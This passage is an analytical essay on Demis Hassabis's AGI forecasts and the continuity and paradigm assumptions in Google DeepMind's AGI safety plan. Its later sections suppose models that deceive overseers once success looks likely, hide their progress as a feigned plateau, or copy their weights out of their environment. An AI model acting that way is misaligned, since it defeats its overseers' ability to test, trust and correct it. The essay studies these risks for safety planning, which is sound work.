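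The loop is only useful if the generated worlds behave like the real one, because an agent trained in an inaccurate world would learn its mistakes too. To test this, the laboratory has been using game engines, which calculate physics accurately, to make simple scenes such as balls rolling down tracks. At the end of 2025 Hassabis said that the models followed Newton's laws only approximately. Their videos looked right to a casual viewer but were not accurate enough for robotics.

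Hassabis also argues that a system that can generate a realistic world must, in a sense, have understood it. But his own tests show that this doesn't necessarily follow, since a video can convince most people even if a ball in it accelerates at the wrong rate. Generating video is also far from long-term planning. At Davos he was talking about realistic scenes of 10 to 20 seconds, which might be enough to plan how to grasp an object. Planning a degree requires predictions about employers and one's own interests years ahead, which a longer video would not provide.

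### Uneven performance

Hassabis calls current AI systems "jagged intelligences" because they can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems easier. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but have still made elementary mistakes in logic.

In April Hassabis gave an example from chess. A model considers a move and correctly identifies it as a blunder, but when it can't find a better one, it plays the blunder anyway. More chess knowledge might not help, because the model has already identified the mistake. It fails to use that evaluation to direct its search. Hassabis had said on the podcast that models did not yet reliably use their thinking time to check their answers, and that developers were perhaps halfway to solving this.

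Other errors have simpler causes. A model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives the word as one or two tokens rather than as separate letters. It may also give a false answer when the right response is "I don't know". It calculates a probability for each possible next token, but that is not the same as confidence in a statement. A model could have high confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still give "Canberra" a low probability as its first word, because the answer could just as well begin with "The capital". AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein system, gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, but it only has to answer one kind of question.

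Inconsistency seems less likely than the other gaps to result from one missing discovery. Hassabis said that developers can fix its separate causes and then see what is left. Little may be left, or the chess example may come from a deeper problem that the small fixes don't address.

### Invention and the mathematics of late 2026

Hassabis considers invention the hardest gap. At Stanford he credited AlphaGo with strategies that people had not found in more than two thousand years of playing Go, but added that there were higher levels of creativity. He wants a system that can pose great problems as well as solve them. In the Davos interview, as Marcus quotes it, he said it did not matter how many Erdős problems (the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) a system solved.

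AI systems might learn to solve problems long before they learn to pose them, because solutions are easier to check. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a developer can generate huge numbers of attempts and train the model on the successful ones. Hassabis made this point on the podcast when he said that coding and mathematics could supply almost unlimited training data. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a new question is worth asking. Mathematicians may need decades to find out how much follows from a conjecture, which is too long to wait for feedback when training a model.

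Events in the autumn of 2026 challenged his view. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Voss's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (2026) mentions criticism that the manuscripts sound confident but are vague.

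If every proof is correct, OpenAI's model has solved a great many problems, but Hassabis said that would not be enough, so the number of manuscripts is not evidence of invention in his sense. Better evidence would be a new concept or conjecture in one of the manuscripts that other mathematicians build on, and this would take time to see.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November is a stronger challenge. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the day after he released it, both the statement and the proof were certified by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support the formal proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives Alpöge's own account of who had the ideas. He started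 from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics, which used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced me".

On this account, a person chose the problem and the approach, and the model contributed mathematics that the person had not fully mastered. That is hard to dismiss as copying, but its originality is hard to judge because, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out, nobody fully understands the proof yet. The physics results of the same month, which include the work on quantum gravity, are similar. Inc. Russia reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig used GPT-6 Astra to find a new way of describing the Standard Model,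 the theory of the known elementary particles, on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists had been trying to do this for more than fifty years. Craig says his method needs more research before anyone can use it.

By the end of 2026, AI systems appeared to have invented methods for solving problems that people had set. Hassabis can still say that no system has posed a great problem or founded a theory by itself. But if existing kinds of model have come this far, better engineering may close more of the gap than he suggested at Davos. However, Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether that model already contained a significant new idea.

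### Short forecasts and unsolved problems

It seems odd to forecast AGI in two to three years while listing research problems that nobody has solved. Some of them are old, such as planning at several time scales, which researchers were already working on in the early 1990s. The list may also be incomplete, since some gaps may not become visible until others are filled. Hassabis said at Stanford that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. That is an impressive record, but his forecast requires him to predict the kind of breakthrough that surprised him.

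His best reply is that research often looks stuck until shortly before it succeeds. DeepMind's first Atari system failed for months to win a single point at Pong, and he wondered whether the team was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. He recalled that when his team set out to solve protein structure prediction with the existing data, most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years away. Every leading lab is now working on the gaps in AI, and most gaps have partial solutions that researchers can improve. There may also be fewer missing ideas than gaps, because one discovery could provide both continual learning and memory, and another both world models and planning.

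These examples are all successes, and a researcher with a different history could name problems that remained unsolved. Forecasting records are less selective evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If Hassabis's forecast stretched by the same factor, two to three years would become two to nine. But Todd attributes progress in this period to methods that developers already had, such as larger training runs and more computing time per answer, so the leaders' record is weak evidence of how well they can predict a discovery.

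A simple calculation shows what the forecast requires. Suppose that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive at random, independently of one another, and on average once every three years. In *t* years one would expect *m* = *t*/3 of them. The chance of none is e^(−*m*), and the chance of exactly one is *m* × e^(−*m*), so the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*).

For three years, *m* is 1, and the chances are 37% for no idea, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. For five years, *m* is 1.67, and the chance of two or more rises to 50%. The table also gives results for a slower and a faster rate.

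| Average time between ideas | At least one in 3 years | At least two in 3 years | At least one in 5 years | At least two in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 12% | 63% | 26% |
| 3 years | 63% | 26% | 81% | 50% |
| 18 months | 86% | 59% | 96% | 85% |

The past does not settle which row to use, because the rate depends on which ideas count as breakthroughs. If we start in 2013 and count the Atari system, AlphaGo in 2016, the transformer in 2017 and the 2024 models that reason at length before answering, there have been four in thirteen years, or about one every three years. If we count only AlphaGo and the transformer, the two examples that set the standard, there has been one every six or seven years. The field also has far more researchers and money than it did in 2017, which is an argument for the fastest rate.

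Whether AGI needs new ideas at all matters about as much as how quickly they arrive. Suppose AGI needs either one or two new ideas, with equal probability, and that one arrives every three years on average. The chance of having enough within three years is then 45%. If there is instead an even chance that AGI needs none, as in the April interview, the figure rises to 72%. Doubling the rate of discovery, with one or two ideas still needed, would raise the original 45% to about the same level.

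These are only the chances of finding the ideas in time, and turning an idea into a system takes more time. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Even if developers now needed only one year, a three-year forecast would leave two years for discovery, and the chance of finding two ideas at the middle rate would fall from 26% to 14%. The ideas would also have to be the right ones, since a breakthrough elsewhere in AI would not give a model a memory. But a missing idea may already be in a published paper whose importance nobody has recognised.

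Hassabis's October forecast is therefore reasonable if AGI needs at most one more idea, or if he seriously doubts that it needs any. If he still thinks it needs two, he must expect such ideas to arrive much faster than they have so far.

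## The approximate continuity assumption

Hassabis has forecast when AGI will arrive, but not how abruptly capabilities will rise before then. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort increase. This growth may not be gradual in calendar time.

The plan needs progress to be both smooth and predictable, which are different properties. If progress is smooth, developers will meet moderately dangerous systems before very dangerous ones. But even smooth progress can surprise everyone if nobody knows when its pace will change, and developers may then prepare for the wrong system.

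Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, praised Google DeepMind for stating its assumptions openly and accepted most of them, but called the approximate continuity assumption "scary as all hell".

### How steep is too steep

The forum post *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) contrasts a true step with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Mathematically, only the true step is discontinuous. If C(*x*) is a system's capability after its inputs have doubled *x* times, continuity means that the gain C(*x* + *h*) − C(*x*) shrinks to zero as *h* does. This would not help a safety team much, because the team cannot make *h* as small as it likes. The next model may use several times the compute of the last one, and the team's precautions need to handle the gain over that whole interval.

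In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump. Suppose four successive doublings of the inputs raise a capability score by 10, 20, 40 and 80 points. The curve has no break, but a team that expected another 40 points from the last doubling gets 80. Under the footnote, this could violate the assumption even if each doubling took ten years.

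So they are assuming a limit on how much a given increase in inputs can improve capability. They do not quantify this limit, and Mowshowitz complained that it was unclear how large an advance would have to be to violate the assumption. He thought that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, successive OpenAI language models, had already been fairly discontinuous, at least to outsiders. A commenter, presumably a co-author of the paper since they wrote of "our definition of continuity", replied that these cases fell firmly within the definition and that the approach was meant to handle larger jumps. The commenter suggested that a new release can look like a leap to users even if its developer saw gradual improvement.

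That reply usefully sets a minimum. The plan is supposed to still work after a bigger step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though it is still unclear how much bigger.

### Tolerable surprises

Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements that are not too large, frequent or general, so they do not need perfect predictability. The examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | A surprise that meets it | A surprise that fails it |
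|---|---|---|
| Not too large | The old model completed a simulated network break-in in 5% of attempts, and the new one completes it in 30% | The old model never completed it, and the new one does so in 95% of attempts |
| Not too frequent | One such surprise in two years, which the safety team drops other work to fix | One with every monthly release, so that the team is still fixing the last when the next arrives |
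| Not too general | A model suddenly designs chemical syntheses well but still cannot run a laboratory or obtain materials | A new training method improves programming, persuasion, planning and laboratory science together |

They limit the size because the harms that worry them most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably. They limit the frequency because emergency work is too expensive for a developer to do all the time. They limit the generality because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will usually fail at something else that the real task requires.

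These reasons apply better to misalignment than to misuse. A criminal who already knows how to run a laboratory can supply the abilities the model lacks, so even a narrow improvement in the model may be enough to make it dangerous. Unreliable models can also be dangerous if a failed attempt does little harm to the person making it. At a 30% success rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately large jump can present some risk.

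### What the plan gains from it

Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. With gradual progress, they can test their methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions along the way. They can also put off addressing the risks of much stronger systems, because their methods only have to work for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale.

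In practice, this means forecasting how a capability will develop and building the defence first. As models get better at hacking, the developer improves its detection of users who ask for help with attacks. Before a model can copy its own weights to an outside computer, the developer strengthens the closed environment it runs in. Shah and colleagues would set a threshold score on their tests for dangerous capabilities and schedule precautions by forecasting when a model will reach it.

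They argue that continuity justifies one kind of foresight, extrapolating from trends, not that it makes foresight unnecessary. They also need to know what current models can do, and they rely on the public for this because millions of users will find abilities that a company may overlook.

The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be. Suppose precautions become necessary at a score of 70, and the developer expects its next model to score 55. If such forecasts are usually right to within 5 points, the developer can wait to take precautions. If they are often wrong by 20, the next model might score 75, so the developer needs the precautions now. If progress were extremely unpredictable, Shah and colleagues write, adequate protection would be unaffordable.

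### Jumps in other technologies

Their first argument for continuity is about technology in general. When thousands of people work on a problem, they split it into many smaller ones, and a leap in one of these often does little for the whole. If a hundred separate lines of research contribute equally to a year's progress and one suddenly achieves ten times its usual amount, total progress that year rises by only 9%. If the parts depend on one another, the leap may achieve even less, because the unsolved parts limit overall progress. Researchers also tend to pick the easiest large gains first.

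The assumption can be checked against history. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched for cases of extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. In several, at least one measure suddenly jumped by more than a century's worth of progress at its previous rate. But they had searched extensively, and in 2020 Grace concluded that the base rate for a discontinuity in AI progress was fairly low. She found the arguments that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies unconvincing, though not decisively so.

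The historical evidence supports a low prior probability for a giant leap, but a safety team should also worry about much smaller ones. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. Together, these increase effective compute roughly elevenfold each year. A jump worth only two years of such progress would be like a 130-fold increase in compute overnight. That is far smaller than a jump worth a century of progress, but it could still overwhelm a safety team.

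The averaging argument also assumes that the lines of research advance at least partly independently. But many lines of AI research use the same models and training methods, so an improvement to a shared method can advance them all at once. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a radically different training technique could cause a discontinuous improvement, but consider it unlikely.

### Forecasting broad scores

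The more direct evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Shah and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 that relate combined scores on many tasks to training compute.

Owen found that combined scores on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, could be predicted to within 20 percentage points for a model with ten times more compute than those used to make the prediction. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute.

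Ruan and colleagues compared many families of language models on eight benchmarks. Using principal component analysis, they found that three combinations of the scores accounted for most of the differences between models. The most important combination, which Shah and colleagues interpret as something like general competence, rose smoothly with compute over a 100,000-fold range.

These results are good evidence that broad ability does not usually jump when developers train a larger model by similar methods. They are weaker evidence that developers can predict that ability well enough, since an error of 20 points is the difference between waiting and acting in the example above. Gadre and colleagues' error is tiny, but an average can be accurate even when the forecasts are far too high for some tasks and far too low for others, and the dangerous ability may be a single task. Ruan and colleagues'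 smooth line shows that a simple pattern fits existing models, but forecasting the next model is harder.

The forecasts also do not reach very far ahead. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months. Shah and colleagues consider a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 technically feasible, which would be four tenfold increases. No single forecast from this literature covers the plan's whole period, so a developer would have to renew its forecasts several times, which is how the plan is meant to work.

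All three studies predate 2025 and measure compute used in training. Developers now also get better answers by giving a model more computing time per question. Older work suggests that performance improves smoothly with this input too. Jones (2021) found that AlphaZero-style agents could trade training compute for computing time during play at a predictable rate, and Li and colleagues (2022) found that the number of programming problems solved rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts. But a forecast based on training compute alone will miss gains from more computing time per question.

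### Emergent abilities

Performance on single tasks improves much less smoothly than the average across many tasks. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until a larger one suddenly does well. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities emerged like this, testing today's model would give no warning that the next one would have them.

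Shah and colleagues searched this literature for the most worrying kind of case, a rise from chance to above 90% in one step, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a leap on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. Hindsight Neglect's creators had chosen the task because language models handled it unusually badly. On most tasks with reported emergence, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points.

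Both leaps also came after training compute rose roughly tenfold or more. Shah and colleagues note that a new model seldom uses that much more compute than every existing one. A developer that tested models with intermediate amounts of compute might have seen gradual improvement. Ruan and colleagues make a similar point about the original studies, which sometimes had only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. Using their own method, they could accurately predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

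Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) think that most apparent leaps come from the scoring. They found that most cases of possible emergence in BIG-Bench were scored by multiple-choice accuracy or by exact match, which gives credit only if the entire answer is right. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and each model in a series gets individual tokens wrong half as often as the one before. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is (1 − *e*)^20, where *e* is the error rate per token.

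| Model | Error rate per token | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Entire answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 6.4 | Under 0.1% |
| B | 16% | 3.2 | 3% |
| C | 8% | 1.6 | 19% |
| D | 4% | 0.8 | 44% |
| E | 2% | 0.4 | 67% |
| F | 1% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens halves with each model, so the improvement is regular, but on exact match model A appears to have no ability. If the developer tests only A and E, the score jumps from nothing to 67%. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced exact match with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the answer into the correct one, and the trends became smoother and easier to predict.

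Multiple-choice tests are misleading in another way, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. If it gives the three wrong answers 35%, 20% and 15%, it picks a wrong one and scores zero. If it gives them 25%, 23% and 22%, it picks the right one and scores full marks. Its confidence in the right answer is the same in both cases, so the score depends on how it divides the other 70% among the wrong answers.

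This explains much of the data, but Shah and colleagues doubt that it is enough to defend their assumption, because in practice people usually care about the score that jumps. If each token in the table is one step of a cyberattack, and any failed step ruins the attack, then the last column is the chance that the attack succeeds. Model A is then harmless but model E is not, and the smooth fall in the error rate per step would not be reassuring.

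They also suspect that the smoother measures depend on hindsight. Researchers looked for them after seeing a leap, but a safety team has to choose its measure beforehand. Even with the right measure, the team would have to convert a forecast of errors per step into a forecast of successful attacks. The formula does this exactly in the table, but real steps differ in difficulty, and a capable model may notice a failure and try something else. Some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have no obvious smoother measure.

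One remedy is to run far more attempts at each task. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of showing no successes. With 5,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. The developer can then detect the ability while successes are still rare and track its growth. This is probably the best practical lesson from the debate, although it is expensive when each attempt is a long task.

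Shah and colleagues have a reasonable case that dramatic surprises from emergence are rare. The stronger claim, that developers can generally foresee such surprises, depends on testing that developers may not do.

### New prompts, tools and thresholds

Most academic studies of emergence vary a model's size and keep its scaffold fixed. The scaffold is everything around the model, such as the prompts, the tools and the software that lets it work in several steps. Developers and users constantly change the scaffold, and Shah and colleagues think that including such improvements might reveal larger jumps in capability. Training a finished model further can also add capabilities with relatively little compute.

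A laboratory can manage this because its staff decide when to introduce a new method and can test the result. The problem is worse if an outsider finds the method. Suppose somebody publishes a short program that makes a released model check its own work and retry, and the model can now complete attacks that it failed in the developer's tests. Everyone with access to the model gains the ability on the same day, although the model's compute has not changed and the research may have taken one person a weekend. The gain could also be general, since checking one's work helps with almost every task. Shah and colleagues value the wide release of models because users discover abilities, but wide release also exposes the public to sudden gains of this kind.

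They consider threshold effects the best argument for future jumps. A system may need a certain coherence in its reasoning before it can do long tasks at all, and once it has that, many abilities might arrive together. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before it answers, is a precedent because it helps larger models but not small ones.

Shah and colleagues reply that the threshold is only the point where one smooth curve crosses another. For example, four models of increasing size might score 30, 34, 38 and 42 when they answer directly, and 20, 30, 40 and 50 when they reason first. The better score for each model is then 30, 34, 40 and 50. Progress speeds up after the crossing but doesn't jump. They add that other technologies have thresholds too, yet discontinuous progress in them is rare.

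This is a fair answer about test scores, but Mowshowitz is concerned about events in the world, which can change abruptly even if the underlying ability grows smoothly. A model might have a reason to deceive its overseers only when the deception is likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of success is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in four successive generations, and it tries only at 90%. There would be no attempts for three generations, then one that would probably succeed. Mowshowitz thinks Shah and colleagues recognise such shifts but give them too little weight.

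Testing models for the ability to deceive, rather than waiting for them to behave badly, would help developers catch deception early. *Continuity Assumptions* proposes testing a model constantly on deception tasks, so that its developer first encounters a system that is bad at deceiving and can learn from it. But a commenter on the post objected that a misaligned system might hide its progress and pretend to have reached a plateau. Continuity makes it likely that clumsy deceivers will exist before skilled ones, but the developer still has to detect one.

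### Yudkowsky's five factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of sudden AI takeoff, named five factors in 2008 that could make progress abrupt:

- **Cascades:** one advance makes a series of others possible.
- **Cycles:** the results of a process feed back into it, as in a nuclear chain reaction.
- **Insight:** a single idea makes many hard problems easier.
- **Recursion:** a system improves the very abilities with which it makes improvements.
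- **Unknown unknowns:** something happens that nobody has thought of.

Shah and colleagues expect all five to matter. They agree that cycles and recursion could drastically speed up progress in calendar time, but for the reasons they have already given, they deny that any of the five will make progress jump relative to inputs.

The answer is convincing for cycles and recursion, because these work largely by increasing research effort, which is one of the inputs. It is less convincing for insight and cascades. An insight can raise capabilities greatly without much extra effort, and for this case Shah and colleagues rely on the claim that single ideas average out across many lines of research. No general argument can rule out unknown unknowns, but a low historical rate of jumps is some evidence about them, since earlier technologies had unknown unknowns too.

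### Counting the work of AI researchers

Because Shah and colleagues treat the work of AI systems as an input, they can say that continuity holds even if AI systems do the research and capabilities shoot up within weeks, since research effort shot up too. A critic can reply that they could say this about almost any leap in capabilities.

Suppose a laboratory has put 500 researcher-years into its systems, and its general capability score rises by 10 points whenever that total doubles. It then runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher day and night for a week, and the score rises by 40 points. If the copies work at human speed, they do 840 researcher-years of work, counting 2,000 hours as a year. The total grows by a factor of 2.7, which should raise the score by about 14 points, so 40 is a large jump. But if each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person, they do 8,400 researcher-years of work.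 The total grows almost eighteenfold, which should raise the score by about 42 points, so the same 40-point rise is close to the trend.

Shah and colleagues' definition lists research effort as an input but gives no unit for it. Unless a laboratory fixes the unit beforehand, it can always find one afterwards that makes the curve smooth. According to a commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares similarly expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves of AGI progress after the fact, but doubt that anyone can pick out the important ones in advance.

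The assumption can still be tested. A leap in capabilities that followed an ordinary increase in compute and little extra research, by people or machines, would clearly refute it. But testing becomes hard when AI systems do most of the research, which is also when a safety team would most want to know whether the assumption still holds.

### Smooth progress with little time

The continuity assumption could be true and still not help if AI improves too quickly. In the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*, a commenter imagined a new learning algorithm that reaches the level of a preschool child after one day of training and superintelligence after two. The post's author replied that a developer with fast enough oversight could still stop partway. Another commenter thought continuity loses its practical value once change happens faster than people can observe it, decide and act.

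By Shah and colleagues' definition, the two-day case would probably be a jump, because two days of training would have produced far more capability than they ever had before. Their definition of continuity rules out a leap caused by a clever algorithm that needs few inputs, but it allows an equally fast rise if AI systems have done an enormous amount of research in those two days. The two would feel much the same to a person trying to respond.

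Daniel Filan (2025), in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, put this problem to Albanie, a research scientist and core contributor to the paper who worked mostly on its assumptions. They recorded the interview soon after the paper's release. Filan pointed out that people need time to run an experiment, think about the result and build a safeguard, and he could not see how they would keep up if capabilities improved smoothly only relative to research effort.

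Albanie answered that the laboratory would have to measure very carefully how well its models can do AI research, and reassess the risks at shorter and shorter intervals. It should always have safeguards that it expects to work for some distance ahead. In Filan's example, a team has safeguards for the next doubling of research input and starts on the following set when input has grown by a factor of 1.3. If growth is steady and a doubling takes a year, the team starts after four and a half months and has seven and a half months left. If a doubling takes three days, it has about 45 hours left.

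No human team could do the work in that time, and Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of it. He called this "a fairly foundational component" of the plan for fast progress. The paper describes an approach that is not primarily aimed at automating safety research, but Albanie explained that the laboratory would concentrate its varied projects on automation if progress accelerated. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that what looks like a leap in calendar time would look more ordinary relative to the amount of AI work going into safety.

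That holds only if safety work speeds up as much as the research that makes models more capable. It may not, because researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's score, but a safeguard can seem to work until a cleverer system defeats it. The laboratory would also have to trust the AI systems doing the safety work. Albanie described the difficulty of using one aligned assistant to align its successor. He thought it highly plausible that developers would be unable to make a strong safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to continue, and said that progress would have to stop if that happened.

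So in the fastest scenarios, the plan ultimately depends on the developer being willing to stop. Continuity gives the developer a point at which it can still stop, but no reason to do so while its competitors continue. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* expected the dangerous period to last a year or two, and thought competition would rule out a pause even then. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine to plan mainly for gradual progress, but he also wants a plan for a sudden leap inside the laboratory. Google should decide beforehand who can halt the work, who must halt it, and what happens next, because the pressure to continue will be greatest at that moment.

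## Whether a missing breakthrough would be a jump

Hassabis thinks AGI may still need new ideas, and these could cause problems for Shah and colleagues' plan in three ways. An idea might raise capabilities all at once, which would violate the continuity assumption. It might replace the present way of building AI, which would violate the assumption that the current paradigm continues. Or, as seems most likely, it might leave both assumptions intact but give models an ability that the plan doesn't yet cover.

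### How much the paradigm includes

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly. It includes learning and search, the growing compute and data behind them, better algorithms, the tools a model can call, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Their examples are large language models and deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) combined with search, for which they cite AlphaGo.

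Hassabis compares the size of any missing breakthroughs to that of AlphaGo and the transformer, which both belong to the current paradigm. Another breakthrough of that size could therefore happen without a paradigm shift.

Albanie told Filan that even giving up transformers would not violate the assumption. He sees transformers as a natural continuation of convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images, because they build in fewer assumptions about the data and rely more on computation. Evolutionary search, which improves a system by varying it and keeping the best versions, would in some sense fit too. Uploading human brains would violate the assumption, as would highly logical systems that used no learning or search. Albanie found it hard to think of a closer example of a violation.

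Filan pointed out that defining the paradigm so loosely makes the assumption easier to believe, but the assumption then justifies fewer research decisions. He imagined an agent that reasons by Bayesian probability and improves with more computation, which might count as part of the paradigm. Albanie replied that it would still require "pretty heavy revisiting" of parts of the plan. So a new technique could fit within the paradigm and still make some of the safety work obsolete.

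### Why they expect it to continue

Shah and colleagues answer two objections. One is that progress will hit a wall before AI becomes capable of severe harm, and the other is that a different paradigm will take over. They make three claims against each:

1. Compute, data and more efficient algorithms drove past progress.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years.
3. This growth will continue to bring meaningful gains in capability.
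4. The current paradigm has a head start over any rival in expertise and investment.
5. While it keeps delivering, developers have less reason to invest in a rival.
6. No mature rival shows anything like the same promise.

For their second claim, Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues. It concluded that none of the constraints it examined (electricity, chips, training data and the time each pass through a network takes) would prevent much larger training runs by 2030. Somebody would still have to pay for those runs, however. Shah and colleagues also give a counterargument to their fifth claim. The cost of training the leading models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and at that rate it would rise eightyfold in five years. The more expensive the current methods become, the more a company would gain from a cheaper alternative.

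Hassabis's view that scaling alone probably won't be enough is consistent with all of these claims, because the third one includes better algorithms. He would disagree with his colleagues only if he thought the missing ideas lay outside learning and search, and nothing he has said suggests he thinks so.

The two objections would also have different consequences if they were right. If progress stalls, much of the safety research becomes irrelevant, but so does the danger it was meant to prevent. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger remains and the plan may not work.

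Filan suggested estimating the risk of a new paradigm from how long the current one has lasted. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has lasted *N* years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it lasts another *n* is (*N* + 1) / (*N* + *n* + 1). A twelve-year-old paradigm therefore has a 13/16, or 81%, chance of lasting another three years and a 13/18, or 72%, chance of lasting another five. The remaining 28% chance of having to start again within five years would be uncomfortable. But the real risk is probably a good deal lower, because the rule ignores the money behind the current paradigm and its lack of a rival, and a paradigm this broadly defined is arguably older than twelve years.

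### Placing the missing ideas

A breakthrough within the paradigm may be smooth or sudden. Transformers for images are an example of a smooth one. They outperformed convolutional networks only when researchers trained them on far more than the one million images in ImageNet, a standard dataset, so a test on ImageNet alone would not have shown their advantage.

A breakthrough would be sudden if its first results were well above those of existing methods. Shah and colleagues expect a radically different training technique to follow its own scaling law, a regular relation between resources and performance. Progress could follow that law smoothly and still jump when developers switched to the technique. For example, if the technique achieved the same result with a hundredth of the compute, the first full-size model trained with it would gain almost two years of progress at once. Shah and colleagues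 consider a jump of this kind unlikely but do not rule it out. The laboratory would probably have tried the technique on small models first, so it might see the jump coming even if nobody else did.

Of the possible missing breakthroughs, world models are the most likely to improve gradually. Systems such as Genie 3 learn from data, and their errors can shrink a little with every version. Some uses could still begin abruptly. If a robot drops a cup whenever it misjudges the position by more than a centimetre, reducing its typical error from 1.2 to 0.8 centimetres makes it useful. But that would do little to improve its ability to write code or give legal advice, so the jump would be limited to a narrow set of uses.

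Better memory could arrive more suddenly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment on puzzle games that come without instructions. The official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI instead let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The change mostly removed a handicap, since OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. But the result shows that performance on long tasks can depend heavily on what a model remembers, and that improving memory may not require a new training run.

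Continual learning could bring smooth or sudden progress, depending on how developers build it. If a developer collects experience, trains the model on it every few months and tests each version before release, progress would look much as it does now. Shah and colleagues even include training after deployment among their methods for making models behave reliably. But if 1,000 copies of a model each worked eight hours a day and shared everything they learned, they would gain four working years of experience every day. After a month, the model would be very different from the one that was safety-tested at release. Experience is a kind of data, so this improvement might still be smooth relative to inputs. It would also be general, because the same method would help with every task the copies did.

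None of these three needs a new paradigm in Shah and colleagues' sense. Continual learning is a form of learning, and planning with a world model is a form of search. Their paradigm assumption will therefore probably still hold after Hassabis's breakthroughs, but mainly because it covers almost everything he might mean by a breakthrough.

### Concepts learned in training and in use

The plan treats what a model learns in training differently from what it learns while working. It covers the risks that arise if a model learns concepts in training that people do not have, because other AI systems would help the human overseers understand the model's reasons.

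Shah and colleagues defer most risks from concepts that a model forms after deployment. They worry about goal drift, a change in a model's goals as it improves its picture of the world. Suppose a model learned in training to protect patients' records, which it understood as files in a hospital database. After deployment, it forms a better concept of a record as any information that reveals a diagnosis. Its goal might now extend to pharmacy receipts, or it might conclude that the old files no longer matter once the same facts are available elsewhere. The developer tested the goal only under the old concept. More generally, learning after deployment might change a model so much that its safety training no longer applies.

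| How a model acquires a new concept | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| In training before release | Yes |
| In later training that the developer runs and checks | Largely |
| By reasoning about a task while in use | No, if this is powerful enough to change its goals |
| By editing its own weights | No |

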